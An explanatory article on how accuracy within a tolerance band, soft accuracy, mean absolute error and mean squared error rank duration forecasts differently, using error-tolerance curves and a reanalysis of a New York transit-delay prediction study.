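# Scoring predictions of durations: accuracy within a tolerance band, mean absolute error and mean squared error

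## What do the four scores measure?

A duration forecast is a prediction of how long something will last, such as a train delay or a car repair. Most people give a single number with no statement of uncertainty, which statisticians call a point forecast. The error is the distance between that number and the actual duration. To combine the errors from many forecasts into one score, someone has to decide how much a large error should count relative to a small one.

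The four scores measure how close forecasts come to the actual durations. Accuracy within a tolerance band, or Acc@c, is the share of forecasts that land within c minutes of the actual duration. Soft@c uses the same band but gives less credit the further a forecast is from the actual duration. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, and mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares. Different forecasters can rank first on the same set of events, depending on which score is used.

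*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) expresses a forecaster's score as the average of S(x, y) over all events, where x is the forecast, y is the outcome, and the scoring function S assigns a number to each pair. All four scores have this form, so they can differ only in S.

It is often unclear what a predicted duration means. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Predictions and the Uncertainty of the Future*, describe asking software developers to predict how long a programming task would take, and then asking what they had meant by the number. For 37% it was the time the task would take if nothing went wrong, for 27% the most likely time, for 9% a time very likely to be enough, and for 5% a time with even odds of proving too short. The remaining 22% did not know. A score uses only the number from each forecast, so it treats all these developers alike.

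### The shape of durations

Durations cannot be negative but have almost no upper limit. Most events of a given kind end fairly soon and a few last very long, so a chart of their durations has a hump on the left and a long tail on the right. The long durations raise the mean well above the median, the duration that half of the events exceed.

In an illustrative set of 1,000 drives to work, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen put the most common driving time at about 30 minutes, the median at about 37 and the mean at about 40. A driver who wanted to be 99% sure of arriving on time would have to allow about 70 minutes. Spells of US unemployment are more skewed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026) gives a mean of 28.1 weeks and a median of 12.6 for November 2026. About 27% of the unemployed had been out of work for less than five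 weeks, and 18% for a year or more. These figures describe spells still in progress, and a count on any one date is more likely to include a long spell than a short one. Computing jobs follow a similar pattern. *SAKURAONE* (2026), an account of a computer cluster for developing language models, reports that most jobs finished within tens of minutes while the runtimes of large jobs had a long tail. New York transit delays are more skewed than any of these. In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) found a median of 13 minutes, a mean of 42.6 and a maximum of 3,752, or more than two and a half days.

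Because durations are skewed, forecast errors are too. A forecast of 15 minutes can be too high by at most 15 minutes, but it can be too low by hours or days. A long series of duration forecasts therefore tends to contain many small errors and a few enormous ones, and the enormous ones cause much of the disagreement between scores.

### The formulas

The absolute error e is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, e = |x − y|. A forecast of 20 minutes has an absolute error of 8 minutes whether the event lasts 12 or 28 minutes. The four scores are defined below, where n is the number of events and Σ is the sum over all of them.

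| Score | Formula | Unit | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acc@c | (number of events with e ≤ c) / n | share from 0 to 1 | higher |
| Soft@c | (1/n) Σ max(1 − e/c, 0) | average credit from 0 to 1 | higher |
| MAE | (1/n) Σ e | minutes | lower |
| MSE | (1/n) Σ e² | minutes squared | lower |
| RMSE | √MSE | minutes | lower |

The number c is the band half-width, the largest error that still counts as a hit. A 5-minute band allows errors of up to 5 minutes either way, so it spans 10 minutes. Plotting Acc@c against c gives the error-tolerance curve.

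Fang and colleagues defined Acc@c and Soft@c. They report both because Acc@c is easy to read and Soft@c still separates forecasts that are all nearly right. Errors of 1 minute and 4 minutes both score 1 under Acc@5, but they score 0.8 and 0.2 under Soft@5. The two scores differ most at the edge of the band, where an error of exactly 5 minutes scores 1 under Acc@5 and 0 under Soft@5. Soft@c can never exceed Acc@c, because no single forecast scores higher under Soft@c than under Acc@c.

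Soft@c is the MAE with every error larger than c reduced to c, then divided by c and subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. This is exact because max(1 − e/c, 0) equals 1 − min(e, c)/c for each error e.

MAE has no upper limit, and each extra minute of error adds the same amount to it, however large the error already is. Under MSE, an extra minute adds more when the error is already large. Going from 9 minutes to 10 adds 19 to the sum of squares, and going from 99 to 100 adds 199. MSE is in squared minutes, which few people can picture, so analysts often report its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in minutes and ranks forecasters in the same order. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors are the same size, so a wide gap between them is a sign that a few errors are much larger than the rest.

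The table below gives what a single forecast earns or costs at five sizes of error.

| Error in minutes | 1 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit under Acc@5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit under Soft@5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit under Acc@20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit under Soft@20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty under MAE | 1 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Penalty under MSE | 1 | 25 | 100 | 3,600 | 360,000 |

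The error grows from one hour to ten hours between the last two columns. The band scores don't change, because the forecast already gets no credit when it is off by an hour. The penalty grows tenfold under MAE and a hundredfold under MSE. One error of 600 minutes counts as much as 60 errors of 10 minutes under MAE, and as much as 3,600 of them under MSE.

Academic forecasters have long used squared error. In the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Gneiting counted 32 papers that summarised forecasts by an average score. Of these, 21 used squared error and 10 used absolute error, with some using both. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of 63 papers used squared error. Businesses moved from squared error towards percentage error. In a 1982 survey that Gneiting cites, 27% of respondents used squared error and 9% used percentage error; in a 2007 survey, 9% used squared error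 and 44% used percentage error.

### Two scores called soft accuracy

The name "soft accuracy" also fits a score that behaves quite differently from Soft@c. This second score gives a forecast full credit anywhere inside the band, where the error e is at most c. For larger errors, the credit is max(0, 1 − (e − c)/w), which falls linearly to zero over the next w minutes.

Both shapes are in use, mostly as rewards for training software. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about video, uses the Soft@c shape. A predicted timestamp earns full credit only at the exact moment, and the credit falls in a straight line to zero at a set number of seconds away. *dm_control* (2020), a library of simulated control tasks such as balancing and reaching, uses the other shape. Its tolerance function returns 1 inside a pair of bounds and, if the user adds a margin, lower values outside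 them. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020), a paper on learning to control simulated machines, describes the straight-line version of this function.

Some scores of this family never reach zero. In *Time-R1* (2025), which trains a language model to reason about dates, the credit for estimating the gap between two events shrinks exponentially with the error in months. At a decay rate of 0.1 per month, an answer one year off earns about 0.30, and an answer five years off earns about 0.002. A forecaster can therefore always gain something by moving closer to the truth, though the gain is tiny when the error is large.

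The two straight-line versions differ most for an error of exactly c, which earns 0 under Soft@c and 1 under the score that decays past the edge. A reader told that a forecaster has a soft accuracy of 0.7 at 20 minutes needs to know which formula produced it. The past-edge score can be calculated from two Soft values as [(c + w) × Soft@(c + w) − c × Soft@c] / w. For a band of 20 minutes and a further stretch of 20, this is 2 × Soft@40 − Soft@20.

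### Bands that grow with the duration

A fixed band is much stricter for long events than for short ones. Five minutes is half of a ten-minute delay but under one per cent of a ten-hour delay. Many evaluators therefore set the band as a share of the duration, using the relative error, e/y.

In software engineering the usual version is pred(25), the percentage of estimates within 25% of the actual value. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) point out in *What accuracy statistics really measure* that it cannot distinguish estimates that are 26% off from estimates that are 260% off, a limitation it shares with Acc@c. They also object to dividing the error by the actual value and prefer to divide by the estimate, because a manager who holds an estimate wants to know how far the outcome may stray from it. Dividing by the estimate can turn a hit into a miss. If the forecast is 100 minutes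 and the event lasts 130, the error is 23% of the actual duration but 30% of the forecast.

A more generous band accepts any forecast within a factor of two of the actual duration. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forecasts of how long computing jobs will take. For a job that takes 100 milliseconds, any forecast from 50 to 200 milliseconds is a hit. The band extends 50 milliseconds below the actual duration and 100 above, but it is symmetric in ratios, which suits a quantity that cannot be negative.

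Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average of relative errors, treats low and high forecasts unevenly. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, since the lowest possible forecast is zero, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. Molakalapalli and colleagues compared forecasts on 165 records of the computing time that language models needed to generate text. GPT-OSS-120B, used without examples, had a MAPE of 94% because its forecasts were far too low. A baseline that always gave the same median runtime had a MAPE of 150%. The language model therefore scored better, even though none of its forecasts fell within a factor of two of the truth, compared with 43% of the baseline's. A smaller practical flaw is that relative error is undefined for an event that a log records as lasting zero minutes.

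Other bands depend on how far away the event is. Caltrans, California's transport department, judges predictions of bus arrivals by a band that narrows as the bus approaches. According to Caltrans' *GTFS Real-Time Trip Updates*, a prediction for a bus 30 minutes away counts as accurate if it is within about 3.4 minutes. At the stop, the limits are 0.26 minutes if the bus comes before the predicted time and 0.41 minutes if it comes after. The limit is tighter for early buses because a rider who trusts the app misses a bus that comes early but only has to wait for one that comes late. All four scores are based on absolute error, so they don't distinguish early arrivals from late ones.

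Scoring also requires a rule for missing forecasts. Molakalapalli and colleagues count an unusable answer as a miss in the factor-of-two score but leave it out of MAE and MAPE. A forecaster could therefore improve its MAE and MAPE by not answering on the hardest events, so they also report how many queries each method answered and make paired comparisons only on queries that both methods answered.

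### Ten events and three forecasters

An invented example is enough to split the scores. Three forecasters, A, B and C, each predict the duration of the same ten events. Their absolute errors in minutes, from smallest to largest, are:

| Forecaster | Absolute errors |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 40, 100 |
| B | 15 every time |
| C | 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 30, 50 |

A is usually excellent but very wrong twice. B is always mediocre. C is usually fairly good but has two bad misses, both smaller than A's.

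| Score | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acc@5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Acc@20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | B |
| Soft@20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 | A |
| MAE | 16 | 15 | 14 | C |
| MSE | 1,166 | 225 | 386 | B |
| RMSE | 34.1 | 15.0 | 19.6 | B |

Under Acc@5, A wins because eight of its forecasts are within 4 minutes, while B and C have none within 5 minutes. Under Acc@20, B wins because its 15-minute errors count the same as no error, while A and C each have two errors outside the band. Under Soft@20, A wins again because its eight close forecasts score between 0.80 and 0.95 each, and its 100-minute miss lowers its score no more than a 20-minute miss would. C wins on MAE because its errors add up to 140 minutes, against 150 for B and 160 for A. B wins on MSE because it has no large errors. Its squared errors sum to 2,250, while C's worst event alone adds 2,500 to its sum and A's adds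 10,000.

Some of these wins depend on a single prediction. If A's worst miss had been 79 minutes instead of 100, A would also have had the best MAE, at 13.9. Its Acc@5, Acc@20 and Soft@20 would not have changed.

The lists of errors do not determine who would win under a relative band, because that also depends on how long each event lasts. B's 15-minute error is a hit for pred(25) if the event lasts an hour, but a miss if it lasts ten minutes.

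They do determine the other soft accuracy, which gives full credit for errors up to 20 minutes and then falls linearly to zero at 40. On this score, B gets 1.00, C 0.85 and A 0.80. Soft@20 ranks the three forecasters in the opposite order (A, C, B), even though both scores could be called "soft accuracy at 20 minutes".

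## When must the scores agree on a ranking?

The scores must agree when one forecaster's error-tolerance curve is at least as high as the other's at every tolerance. The curve plots Acc@c against c, so Acc@5 and Acc@20 are two of its points, and the other scores are areas above or below it. In *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024) define performance as a probability distribution and complain that researchers confuse it with the scores that summarise it. The curve is that distribution for the size of forecast errors, so two forecasters with the same curve tie on every score in the table of formulas.

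### Building the curve

Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, proposed the curve to compare models that predict quantities. They modelled it on the ROC curve, which compares models that sort cases into two classes. To draw the curve, they sort the errors from smallest to largest and, starting at a tolerance of zero, plot the share of errors no larger than each error size. The curve never falls, because a wider tolerance can only add hits, and it reaches 1 at the largest error.

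These are the heights of the curves for the three forecasters in the ten-event example:

| Tolerance in minutes | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

A's curve climbs early and then stays flat over a long stretch, which is typical of a forecaster with a few very large errors. B's curve has a single jump, at 15 minutes.

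Bi and Bennett found that the area over the curve approximates the average error. For one model of an industrial process, the area was 0.2209 and the mean absolute error was 0.2215. When they plotted squared errors instead, the area was 0.0875 and the mean squared error was 0.0888. The areas may be smaller because they join the plotted points with straight lines. The true curve rises in steps, so each sloping line cuts a small triangle off the area above it. Bi and Bennett attribute the shortfall to errors larger than any in the sample, which is less likely because the sample average leaves those errors out too.

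The triangles are negligible in a large sample, but not in a sample of ten. B's line runs from zero to the jump at 15 minutes, which halves the area from 15 to 7.5. The area falls from 16 to 10.8 for A and from 14 to 11.05 for C, so C would rank last despite having the lowest MAE. With steps instead of lines, the area equals the MAE exactly, and all the results below use steps.

### Four scores from one curve

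The curve for a single event is a step that rises from 0 to 1 when the tolerance reaches the error e. The curve for many events is the average of these steps, so an identity that holds for one step also holds for the average.

**Soft@c is the average height of the curve from 0 to c.** For an error of 8 minutes and a band of 20, the step has height 1 for the last 12 of the 20 minutes. Its average height is therefore 12/20, or 0.6, which equals the credit 1 − 8/20. In general, the step has height 1 for c − e minutes, or for none if e is larger than c, so its average height is max(1 − e/c, 0).

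**Soft accuracy with decay past the edge is the average height of the step from c to c + w.** If the error e is at most c, the step has height 1 throughout, so the credit is 1. If e lies between c and c + w, the step has height 1 for the last c + w − e minutes, and dividing by w gives a credit of 1 − (e − c)/w. The formula that obtains this score from two Soft values subtracts the area up to c from the area up to c + w.

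**MAE is the area between the curve and 1.** For one event, the gap between the step and 1 is a rectangle of height 1 and width e, so its area is e.

**MSE is the same area, weighted by 2t at each tolerance t.** For an error of 8 minutes, the weight rises linearly from 0 to 16 across the rectangle, so the weighted area is that of a triangle with base 8 and height 16, which is 64, or 8².

In symbols, where ∫ stands for the area over the given range of t:

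| Score | Formula | Range of t |
|---|---|---|
| Soft@c | (1/c) ∫ Acc@t dt | 0 to c |
| Soft accuracy with decay past the edge | (1/w) ∫ Acc@t dt | c to c + w |
| MAE | ∫ (1 − Acc@t) dt | 0 upwards |
| MSE | ∫ 2t (1 − Acc@t) dt | 0 upwards |

As a check, the table below splits the area above C's curve at each step. Between tolerances a and b, a gap of height g adds g(b − a) to MAE and g(b² − a²) to MSE.

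| Tolerance in minutes | Gap between curve and 1 | Adds to MAE | Adds to MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 36.0 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| 9 to 30 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 163.8 |
| 30 to 50 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 160.0 |
| Total | | 14.0 | 386.0 |

Both totals match the scores calculated directly from the errors. Only two of C's predictions are off by more than 9 minutes, but the part of the curve beyond 9 minutes accounts for 44% of C's MAE and 84% of its MSE.

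The same method works for other penalties. Diebold and Shin (2015), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Loss Distance*, proposed ranking forecasts by the area between the distribution of a forecaster's penalties and that of a perfect forecaster. They proved that this area always equals the average penalty, so ranking forecasts by it is the same as ranking them by average penalty. They also point out that researchers who study durations already knew the result in another form, that the average lifetime is the area under the curve showing the share of a group still alive at each age.

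### When one curve is never below the other

If A's curve is never below B's, then A does at least as well as B on every score that averages over events a penalty that never decreases as the absolute error grows.

To prove this, we sort each forecaster's errors from smallest to largest and compare them rank by rank. Let t be B's k-th smallest error. At least k of B's errors are within t, and A's curve is at least as high as B's at t, so at least k of A's errors are also within t. A's k-th smallest error is therefore no larger than B's. Since this holds at every rank, A's penalty is no larger than B's at each rank, and so its average penalty is no larger either. Bi and Bennett use this pairing to show that MAE and MSE can rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross.

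The converse is also true. Acc@c never rewards a larger error, for any c. If A does at least as well as B on every score with this property, it does so on Acc@c at every tolerance, so its curve is never below B's. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

One forecaster can dominate another and still tie with it on Acc@c, as happens on Acc@20 when all the errors are under 20 minutes. If their curves differ, the dominant forecaster has a lower MAE and MSE, because every extra minute of error raises both scores. So when two forecasters have equal MAEs, neither dominates the other unless their curves are identical.

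Few pairs of forecasters meet the condition. Diebold and Shin think it is so strict that one forecast is unlikely ever to dominate another. The dominant forecaster must do at least as well as the other at the tightest tolerances and also at the loosest, where a single large error can put it behind. None of the three forecasters in the ten-event example dominates another.

### When the curves cross

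If A's curve is higher at one tolerance and B's is higher at another, the Acc@c ranking depends on the tolerance chosen. A scores higher at tolerances from 1 minute to just under 15, and B scores higher from 15 minutes to just under 100. In the transit study, Fang and colleagues report that their language model had the best Acc@5 while conventional regression models had lower MAE and MSE, so its curve must cross theirs too.

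Soft@c can change winners at a much wider band than Acc@c, because it averages the curve from zero and so includes A's early lead. At 15 minutes, the area under A's curve is 10 and under B's is 0. B then gains 0.2 on A for each extra minute of tolerance up to 40 minutes and 0.1 for each minute after that, so it catches up at 90 minutes. Soft@60 therefore ranks A first, although B has been ahead on Acc@c since 15 minutes. Once the band is wider than every error, Soft@c ranks forecasters in the same order as MAE.

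MAE and MSE can agree on a ranking even when the curves cross. The curves for A and B cross, but B beats A on both scores. Dominance requires agreement among a very large family of scores, including some that nobody would use, such as one that penalises only errors above 99 minutes. Without dominance, the few scores that matter to a user may or may not agree.

Some crossings are due to chance. A curve from a few dozen events is a rough estimate, and one large error can push its far end below the other curve's. Bi and Bennett suggest measuring the largest vertical distance between two curves, which is the statistic in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. For A and B, this distance is 0.8, at tolerances from 4 minutes to just under 15. But the standard test assumes independent samples, and two forecasters who predict the same events tend to miss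 the same ones.

Econometricians have developed tests specifically for forecasts. Jin, Corradi and Swanson (2016), in *Robust Forecast Comparison*, test the hypothesis that a benchmark forecaster is at least as good as all its rivals under every penalty in a broad class. The false-alarm rate of these tests is correct only in the least favourable case. Corradi, Jin and Swanson (2023), in *Robust forecast superiority testing*, offer replacements without that defect.

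### When the curves cross only once

Suppose that predictor A has higher accuracy than predictor B at tolerances below t* and lower accuracy at tolerances above it. If A has a higher MAE than B, it also has a higher MSE.

The proof compares weights. MAE gives every minute of tolerance a weight of 1, and MSE gives it a weight of 2t. Dividing all the MSE weights by the constant 2t* leaves the ranking unchanged and turns them into t/t*, which is below 1 before the crossing and above 1 after it. All of A's advantage lies before the crossing and all of B's lies after it. Moving from MAE to MSE therefore shrinks A's advantage and enlarges B's. If A's was already the smaller under MAE, it is still the smaller under MSE. As an inequality:

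MSE of A − MSE of B ≥ 2t* × (MAE of A − MAE of B)

If the right-hand side is positive, the left-hand side is too, so A cannot win on MSE and lose on MAE. If the right-hand side is negative, the left-hand side can have either sign, so A can lose on MSE and still win on MAE.

C and B are an example of the permitted reversal. C's curve is higher from 6 to 15 minutes, B's is higher from 15 to 50 minutes, and the two are equal everywhere else.

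| | C's advantage, 6 to 15 minutes | B's advantage, 15 to 50 minutes | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (MAE) | 6.0 | 5.0 | C by 1 |
| Area with weight 2t (MSE) | 134 | 295 | B by 161 |

C also beats B on Soft@c at every band wider than 6 minutes, because B never fully makes up C's lead at narrow bands. B does fully make up A's lead, and it beats A on both MAE and MSE.

Bi and Bennett's simulations contain a similar reversal. They generated 200 data points from a known formula and added random noise with more outliers than a normal distribution. One model always predicted the average, and another used the correct formula but added 1.5 to every prediction. The shifted model did worst at small tolerances, since nearly all its errors were around 1.5, but overtook the constant model at larger ones. The constant model did better on the area over the curve for absolute errors (1.45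 against 1.58), but the shifted model did better for squared errors (3.20 against 3.32).

The result extends well beyond MSE. *Variance Contracts* (2020), a paper on the design of insurance policies, gives the general form and credits it to Karlin and Novikoff (1963). If the curves cross once and A has the higher MAE, B does at least as well under every convex penalty, where each extra minute of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the minute before. Examples are cubed error and the average number of minutes by which errors exceed a fixed allowance, which corresponds to an insurer's average payout above a deductible. The result does not extend to Acc@c or Soft@c, because extra minutes add nothing to the penalty once the error is outside the band, and A does beat B on Acc@5 despite its higher MAE.

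*Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) explains that agreement among all convex penalties is a weaker condition than dominance. More pairs of forecasters therefore satisfy it, including some whose curves cross several times. One forecaster does at least as well as another under every convex penalty if, for every tolerance, the area above the first forecaster's curve to the right of that tolerance is no larger than the area above the second's.

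If two forecasters' accuracy curves cross twice, the one who leads at small tolerances can have the worse MAE but the better MSE. Suppose G has errors of 1, 20, 20 and 20 minutes on four events, and H has errors of 5, 5, 5 and 40. G leads at tolerances from 1 to 5 minutes, H from 5 to 20, and G again from 20 to 40. H has the lower MAE (13.75 against 15.25), but G has the lower MSE (about 300 against 419). Applying the single-crossing result therefore requires counting the crossings out to the largest error. Bi and Bennett cut their charts off at the largest error of a model that always predicts the average, so a later crossing may not appear.

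### What the curve leaves out

Like the four scores, the curve ignores whether an error is an overestimate or an underestimate. Jin and colleagues take the direction into account, requiring the better forecaster to have no more overestimates beyond any given size than the other, and no more underestimates. It then wins under every penalty that grows with distance from zero, including penalties that treat the two directions differently. This condition is stricter than dominance on the error-tolerance curve, where fewer large overestimates can make up for more large underestimates.

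The curve also doesn't show which error belongs to which event. Suppose that on the same ten events, P's errors are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 1 minutes, and Q's are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11. Q is closer on nine of the ten events. But when sorted, P's errors run from 1 to 10 and Q's from 1 to 9, then 11, so P dominates and no score based only on the size of the errors can put Q ahead. A transit agency might reasonably choose Q if the tenth event was a minor delay and the other nine stranded thousands of people.

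Nor is the curve a fixed measure of what a forecaster knows, because the best number to report depends on the score.

Relative error needs a separate curve, with the error as a share of the actual duration on the horizontal axis. The height of that curve at 25% is pred(25), and the area above it is MAPE. The same rules hold on the new curve, but a forecaster who dominates on one curve may not dominate on the other. For example, suppose one forecaster misses a 10-minute event by 20 minutes and a 100-minute event by 5, while a second misses them by 6 and 21. The first dominates on absolute error, because 5 is less than 6 and 20 is less than 21, but its MAPE is 102.5%, against 40.5% for the second.

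## How did the ranking reverse for New York transit delays?

Fang and colleagues reported results for eight methods of predicting how long a transit delay in New York will last. A language model had the best Acc@5, while a regression model had the lowest MAE and MSE. The error-tolerance curves of these two models cross at a tolerance between 10 and 30 minutes.

### The delays

The data come from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses and sends passengers short text alerts about disruptions. For example, the MTA alerted passengers that northbound R trains were delayed because of a train with a mechanical problem at Elmhurst Avenue. The study covers 21,092 events since April 28, 2020, of which 85% were on the subway and 12% on buses.

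The alerts do not record how long each event lasted, so Fang and colleagues inferred it. They gave all the alerts for an event to a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and asked whether any announced the end of the event, for instance by reporting that service had resumed. They took the majority of eight answers for each event. The duration is the time from the first alert to the one that announced the end.

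An end time given in the first alert is often wrong. At 1:08 am on March 23, 2023, the MTA announced that a detour for roadworks at 34th Street would last until 5 am. It gave the all-clear at 9:23 am.

Half of all events lasted 13 minutes or less, but the typical duration depends heavily on the cause. These are the five largest categories, which cover 93% of events:

| Category | Share of events | Median, minutes | Mean, minutes | Longest, minutes |
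|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train mechanical | 35.8% | 9 | 14.6 | 3,752 |
| External factors | 22.3% | 22 | 91.2 | 3,597 |
| Passenger incident | 19.4% | 11 | 15.4 | 551 |
| Operational | 8.7% | 49 | 94.6 | 3,646 |
| Signal control | 6.8% | 42 | 62.8 | 636 |

External factors include police activity, fires and debris on the tracks, and operational events include detours and crew shortages. These two categories make up 31% of events but about two-thirds of the minutes of disruption (calculated from the table). A forecaster can therefore predict most events well and still do badly on the ones that account for most of the minutes.

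### The forecasters

Four of the eight forecasters are language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama Instruct, Qwen Instruct, Qwen Math and the DeepSeek model that also inferred the end times. The Instruct models are general-purpose assistants, and the other two specialise in mathematical reasoning. Each model read the alert and wrote an answer containing a number of minutes. Fang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each prediction several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The models in the main results earned partial credit for predictions inside a tolerance band. By the end of training, nearly every answer contained a usable number, so missing predictions have little effect on the comparison.

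Two other forecasters use support vector regression (SVR), a standard method for predicting a quantity from a list of features. One uses features that the language model GPT-5-Pro extracted from the alerts, such as the type of incident and the stations affected. The other has the lowest MAE and MSE in the study, but the paper describes its features inconsistently. According to the tables, they are counts of word fragments sorted into 512 groups. According to the body of the paper, they come from a frozen encoder, a language model that converts text into features without further training.

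The paper also describes all its regressors as trained to minimise squared error, but SVR normally isn't. According to scikit-learn's *SVR*, the manual page for the software used in the study, training does not penalise predictions within a set distance of the actual value. LORIA's *Support Vector Regression*, a tutorial from a French computer science laboratory, presents this as the main difference between SVR and methods that use squared error. Beyond the set distance, the usual penalty grows in proportion to the error, so SVR training is closer to minimising MAE than MSE.

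The last two forecasters are simple averages. The category mean predicts the average duration of past events of the same type. The global mean always predicts the average duration of all past events, about 43 minutes.

Fang and colleagues do not give the number of events in the test, but it can be estimated from their percentages. They list how much each regressor improves on the Acc@5 of the global mean, and every figure corresponds to a whole number of events if the global mean had 65 hits. The SVR with extracted features improved by 983.1%, which makes 704 hits. Its Acc@5 was 0.334, so the test must have had between 2,105 and 2,110 events, a range that includes a tenth of the full data (2,109).

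### The results

The best value in each column is in bold.

| Forecaster | MAE | MSE | Acc@5 | Acc@10 | Acc@30 | Acc@60 | Acc@120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | 39.85 | 19,443 | **0.471** | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.931 |
| Qwen Instruct | 38.48 | 19,110 | 0.431 | **0.637** | 0.807 | 0.876 | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek distill | 38.43 | 18,833 | 0.426 | 0.596 | 0.795 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
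| Qwen Math | 39.95 | 19,638 | 0.417 | 0.578 | 0.788 | 0.869 | 0.930 |
| SVR, word fragments | **30.93** | **13,174** | 0.349 | 0.563 | 0.813 | 0.899 | **0.954** |
| SVR, extracted features | 35.68 | 17,724 | 0.334 | 0.555 | **0.826** | 0.901 | 0.945 |
| Category mean | 41.72 | 15,370 | 0.226 | 0.430 | 0.692 | 0.793 | 0.947 |
| Global mean | 50.59 | 17,631 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.376 | **0.914** | 0.947 |

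Llama Instruct's predictions fall within 5 minutes of the actual duration (Acc@5) 35% more often than the word-fragment SVR's, but its MAE is 29% higher and its MSE 48% higher. On about 2,109 events, the Acc@5 gap is about 257 predictions, or around eight standard errors, which is far more than chance would produce. The exact size of the gap is less certain because the table shows only the best run for each language model, from a study with 80 training runs.

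The study also reports Soft@c at the same five tolerances, which makes twelve scores in all. Six of the eight forecasters come first on at least one of them. The exceptions are DeepSeek distill and the category mean.

All four language models have a higher MSE than the global mean, which ignores the alert. The category mean has a higher MAE than any of the language models but a lower MSE. Fang and colleagues explain that the category mean is often moderately wrong but avoids the extreme errors that dominate MSE.

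### Where the language model loses its lead

Llama Instruct is ahead of the word-fragment SVR by 0.038 at 10 minutes and behind by 0.022 at 30. If the gap changed at a steady rate, the curves would cross at about 23 minutes.

The Soft scores suggest that the curves crossed before 23 minutes. Soft@c is the average height of the curve up to c, so the scores at 10 and 30 minutes give the average height between those tolerances. It is 0.712 for Llama Instruct and 0.726 for the SVR. If the gap had changed steadily and the curves had crossed at 23 minutes, Llama Instruct would have had the higher average. If the SVR instead quickly reached its lead of 0.022 and then kept it, the curves would have crossed at about 13 minutes.

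The same method shows where the difference in MAE comes from. MAE is the area above the curve, and the Soft scores divide that area into ranges of tolerance. For example, an error of 50 minutes adds 10 minutes to the first range below, 20 to the second and 20 to the third. The figures below are derived from the published scores.

| Range in minutes | Llama Instruct | SVR, word fragments | Difference |
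|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 6.23 | 6.76 | −0.53 |
| 10 to 30 | 5.77 | 5.48 | +0.29 |
| 30 to 60 | 5.04 | 4.02 | +1.02 |
| 60 to 120 | 5.76 | 4.14 | +1.62 |
| Over 120 | 17.05 | 10.53 | +6.52 |
| Total (MAE) | 39.85 | 30.93 | +8.92 |

Llama Instruct's better accuracy at small tolerances lowers its mean absolute error by about half a minute, but its worse accuracy at larger tolerances raises it by almost nine and a half minutes. Most of that increase comes from the part of its errors beyond two hours.

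About 6.9% of its predictions are off by more than two hours, compared with 4.6% of the SVR's, or roughly 146 events compared with 97. These huge errors average about six hours for both models. Under MAE, its roughly 49 additional huge errors outweigh its 257 additional predictions within 5 minutes of the actual duration.

If the two curves cross only once, Llama Instruct's higher MAE implies that its MSE is also higher. The published figures are consistent with a single crossing, but they cannot rule out another one between the reported tolerances or beyond two hours.

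### A second reversal, inside the 5-minute band

The order of three of the language models also reverses between Acc@5 and Soft@5, which use the same band. Of the three, Qwen Instruct has the highest Acc@5 and the lowest Soft@5, while Qwen Math has the lowest Acc@5 and the highest Soft@5.

The reason is how close their hits are. Only hits earn credit, so Soft@c equals Acc@c multiplied by the average of 1 − e/c among the hits. Rearranging this gives the average error among the hits:

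average error among hits = c × (1 − Soft@c / Acc@c)

For Qwen Instruct, this is 5 × (1 − 0.193/0.431), or about 2.8 minutes. The last column below is calculated in this way.

| Forecaster | Acc@5 | Soft@5 | Average error among hits, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Instruct | 0.431 | 0.193 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek distill | 0.426 | 0.207 | 2.6 |
| Qwen Math | 0.417 | 0.219 | 2.4 |
| Llama Instruct | 0.471 | 0.218 | 2.7 |
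| SVR, word fragments | 0.349 | 0.183 | 2.4 |

If the errors of the hits were spread evenly from 0 to 5 minutes, their average would be 2.5 minutes. Qwen Instruct's hits are more often near the edge of the band, and Qwen Math's are more often near the centre. Qwen Math has about 30 fewer hits, but their average error is smaller.

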